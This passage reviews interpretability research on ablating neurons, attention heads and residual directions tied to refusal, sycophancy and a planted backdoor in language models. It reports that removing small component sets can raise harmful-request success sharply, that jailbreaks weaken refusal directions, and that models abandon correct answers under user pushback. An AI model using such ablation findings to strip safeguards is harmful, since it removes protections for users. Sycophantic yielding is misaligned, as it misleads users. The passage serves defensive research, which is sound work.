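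Reading the full replies changes how the 64% should be interpreted. Zeroing the 50 neurons changed the form of Qwen3-4B's reply to 80% of 520 harmful requests, but only three replies complied, all with disclaimers. In 57% of cases, the model replaced a stock refusal with a warning that the act is illegal or unethical. Another 18% became unclear, and some of these began an article or a story before changing course. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control how the model words a refusal, and that the decision to refuse is made elsewhere.

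Reading replies doesn't help if they are sorted into crude categories. On the original 16 prompts, the same paper counts 12 of 14 refusals as flipping to compliance, based on replies cut off at 60 tokens. This result probably differs from the three in 520 because it uses a looser definition, under which any reply without the usual refusal wording counts as compliance.

The conclusion about wording applies to these 50 neurons, but a larger set can also control the decision to refuse. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu et al., 2026) uses gradient descent to choose a whole set at once instead of ranking components one by one. Removing a set with about 3% of a model's attention heads and 0.8% of its neurons raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%. The model kept 92.1% of its general ability, so the set was fairly, but not perfectly, specific. The method did better on a backdoor, a response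 to a trigger that experimenters had trained into the model. Removing 0.42% of the components cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0.4% and preserved over 99% of general ability. A behavior planted by fine-tuning may be easier to isolate than one that emerged from ordinary training.

### High scores without removal effects

Liu and colleagues applied the same score to eight behaviors in Qwen3-4B and found 50 high-scoring neurons for each. Removing them reduced the logit gap by 64% for refusal and 80% for sycophancy. Removal had no effect for the other six, which included choosing between English and Chinese, recalling facts and writing code.

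One proposed explanation is that the score works when later training has opposed a habit from pretraining and the MLP blocks carry that opposition. A ratio that compares the last layer's contribution with the signal already in the residual stream predicted the effect on refusal fairly well across 13 models (R² = 0.81). But the ratio's thresholds were set after the results were known, and two models with the same 39% reduction in refusal had ratios of 0.62 and 0.20. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the top-scored neurons had no effect on refusal, however many were removed.

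Their experiment on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, shows that an edit can fix the targeted behavior and still do harm. When the user objected, the model abandoned a correct answer on 36.7% of 30 questions. Removing 20 neurons reduced this to 0%. But removing ten neurons also reduced the rate at which the model corrected false claims in a user's question, from 51.5% to 0% on 200 prompts. The neurons apparently make the model more likely to dispute whatever came before, whether that was a user's false claim or its own correct answer. Doubling the output of ten neurons raised the correction rate from 52% to 88%, but it might also make the model abandon correct answers more often.

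Removing one of these neurons changed one of 16 answers, removing another changed two, and removing both changed five. They would count as substitutes under the additivity test, but additive effects can also look like substitution when measured by a count of answers or by accuracy. Measuring all three removals on the gap itself would show whether the neurons are substitutes or their effects are additive.

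### Heads that hold refusal back

*Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) describes an edit with the opposite aim, to make models refuse more. The study covers reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In some poorly protected models, a probe trained to predict refusal gave high readings while the model was reasoning about a harmful request, then low readings over the last few tokens before the answer. To find the cause, the researchers fed each attention head's output into the probe separately, and found that a small share of heads pushed strongly against refusal.

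Switching off the heads selected at a 3% cutoff brought harmful outputs below 10%. Two of the models had started at 31% and 32% on one benchmark. This drop is better evidence than the accompanying rise in the probe's reading, because the same probe had selected the heads. A 10% cutoff more than doubled the reading, but the researchers did not generate replies at that cutoff because removing many heads can make the text collapse.

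Collapse may also have affected the 3% result, since a classifier that looks for harmful content will pass garbled text. Yin and colleagues rescaled the outputs to limit the damage, but they do not report removing random heads for comparison. They also do not report testing the ablated models' general ability or counting how often those models refused harmless requests. The models may have become safer because they lost the suppressing heads, because they were damaged, or because they now refused almost everything.

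The researchers list self-repair and possible harm to other abilities as reasons not to rely on ablation. They preferred to fine-tune two models on the 700 examples with the largest drop in the probe's reading. This cut harmful outputs to 3% and 5% on the same benchmark, with a loss of at most one point on a test of general knowledge. Those general knowledge scores come from the fine-tuned models, so they don't show whether removing heads harms other abilities.

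### Sycophancy heads and an unsigned measure

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) had Gemma-2-9B play characters who agree with others for different reasons: to keep harmony, to win approval or to avoid conflict. They zeroed 96 attention heads one at a time and used KL divergence to measure how much the next-token distribution changed. Of these heads, 26 mattered more for the harmony-seeking character than for the other two, and none was selective for either of those two.

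They then removed heads together. These are some of the results for the harmony-seeking character.

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Joint effect / sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 3 and 9 in layer 22 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 |
| Heads 10 and 11 in layer 22 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 |
| Top six | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.18 |
| Top ten | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.96 |

Jain and colleagues call the first pair synergistic and the second redundant, meaning that the heads can substitute for each other. The additivity test implies the reverse. Substitution explains heads 10 and 11 especially poorly. Their single effects were 0.005 and 0.011, so removing both moved the prediction less than removing either one alone. Two heads that push the prediction in opposite directions would produce this result.

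The choice of measure makes even that reading uncertain. KL divergence records how far a prediction moved but not in which direction. For small changes, it is about half the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes δ across the vocabulary. If the logit changes from heads a and b simply add, then

joint effect = effect of a + effect of b + Cov(δ_a, δ_b).

The joint effect can therefore range from zero, when the two changes are equal and opposite, to twice the sum, when they are identical. All six pairs in the study have ratios within this range, from 0.16 to 1.74, so heads that don't interact could have produced every one of them. Identifying substitutes would require a signed measure, such as the logit difference between agreeing and disagreeing.

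Removing the top ten heads together had 12 times the effect of removing the top six, which nobody could have predicted from the effects of removing each head alone. Yet even removing all ten had only 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of disabling a full layer, depending on the character. The heads that stood out individually are therefore a poor target for an edit meant to remove sycophancy.

The study also replaced each head's output with its average. For head 10, zeroing the output had 10.8 times the effect of this replacement. The high ratio means that the average did almost no damage, so the model evidently relied on the constant part of that head's output. Jain and colleagues misread such a ratio as a sign of information that the average cannot replace.

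Another pair of experiments shows that directions can be sufficient to produce a behavior without being necessary for it. Adding eight directions associated with the approval-seeking character to a neutral run reproduced 98% of that character's shift in behavior, but removing the character's directions from its own runs had less than 7% of the effect of disabling the layer.

### Repeated searches for safety neurons

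In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for backup neurons in ten vision-language models, which process images as well as text. They selected neurons whose activity distinguished refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. They then replaced each candidate's activation with its average over harmless requests, and kept the candidate if this lowered the probability of a refusal much more than the same change did in 300 control neurons. They fixed the neurons they kept at those averages and searched again, for three rounds in all.

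In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds confirmed 76, 22 and 7 neurons, respectively. In the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-9B, the first round found 50 and the second found 55. A single search would have found 38% to 78% of the total, depending on the model.

Li and colleagues attribute the neurons found in later rounds to self-repair. Some of these neurons may well be backups, but each round tested at most 500 of roughly 2,000 candidates, so later rounds could also have found neurons that the first round never tested. Searching again with the first group left intact would show how many of the later neurons depend on that group's removal. The paper reports joint effects only for the complete sets, so it is unclear how much the later neurons add.

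Removing all 105 neurons from Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered its refusal rate by 21 percentage points on held-out prompts from the same sources and by 16.5 points on a different set of questions. GPT-4o judged the full replies. Across the ten models, the reduction on the second set ranged from 2 to 21 points. General ability barely declined, with accuracy changing by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested on MMLU.

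Some of these neurons also affect wording more than decisions. In Gemma-4-31B, removing them cut stock refusal phrases by 23.5 points on one set of questions, but judged refusals fell by only 2. On another set, the two measures fell almost equally, so the same neurons can appear to control the phrasing or the decision, depending on the prompts.

The search for neurons that respond to harmful images shows why edits should be tested on new data. It found between zero and nine such neurons per model, with one in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Removing that neuron lowered refusal by 40 points on held-out images from the same collection but did not lower it on a separate benchmark.

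### Redundancy protects good and bad behavior alike

Deleting a behavior requires breaking every route that is sufficient to produce it. An editor with an independent 90% chance of finding each of five routes succeeds only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Redundant routes also make a safeguard harder to remove. An attack with an independent 50% chance of disabling each of five routes disables all of them only 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

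Ordinary safety training does not seem to provide this protection. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) examines directions in the residual stream, which many components can write to. Earlier research had found several directions related to refusal. But in four models, removing just one made harmful requests succeed far more often, so one part can be indispensable to a behavior even when several contribute to it.

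Their training method builds in substitutes:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing.
2. Remove it from the activations, along with every direction found earlier.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests anyway, while keeping its replies to harmless requests close to the original ones.
4. Repeat, for ten rounds in total.

The researchers compared this with a variant that removes only the latest direction in each round. In Llama3-8B, both versions produced five directions that noticeably increased refusal of harmless requests when added one at a time, so the two looked similar by that test. But when the researchers removed all ten directions together, harmful requests succeeded 1% of the time with the full method and 97% with the variant.

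The routes are not fully independent. Jailbreaks weakened all five active directions at once, by 10% to 58% depending on the attack and the direction. The other five hardly activated on any prompt, so the model may also refuse by means that no single direction captures. Across five models and six kinds of attack, the attacks' average success rate fell from 28.4% to 1.6%. The best rival defense lowered it to 2.1%, and the difference between the two defenses could be due to chance. Compliance with harmless requests that sound harmful also fell, from 98% to 92% in Llama3-8B and from 72% to 46% in Llama2-7B.

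### Which checks the studies made

The table covers the main removal experiments in each study.

| Study | Joint removal | Second replacement value | Matched control | Other tasks after removal | Internal measure and full replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, and pairs | No | Yes, random neurons from the same layers | For sycophancy, correction of false claims | Both |
| Yin and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | Both |
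| Jain and colleagues | Yes, pairs and groups | Yes, for single heads | For directions, not for groups of heads | Other characters only | Next token only |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | No | For single neurons, not for the whole set | Yes | Both |
| Coalson and Hong | Yes, of directions | No | A variant trained without joint removal | Only with the directions in place | Full replies |

The Qwen3-4B study tested only zero as a replacement value for the 50 neurons, so it is unclear what they contribute. Zeroing them may have removed only a constant push toward stock refusals, which a little retraining could restore. The vision-language study replaced neuron activations only with their averages over harmless requests, and setting them to zero could have a larger or smaller effect.

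The lack of random sets for comparison matters most for the refusal-suppression heads, where general damage to the model could explain the whole result, and less for the vision-language models, whose scores on other tests hardly changed. Without the replies, we can't tell whether editing the sycophancy heads reduces sycophancy, because a shift in the first token of a character's answer may not make the answer any less agreeable.

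When edits were meant to remove knowledge, brief retraining revealed much of the knowledge that had only been suppressed, but the four studies of existing models report no attempt to bring back the behavior they had reduced. They measured what the models did immediately after the removal, so anyone who plans to release or further train an edited model would have to test separately whether retraining restores the behavior.
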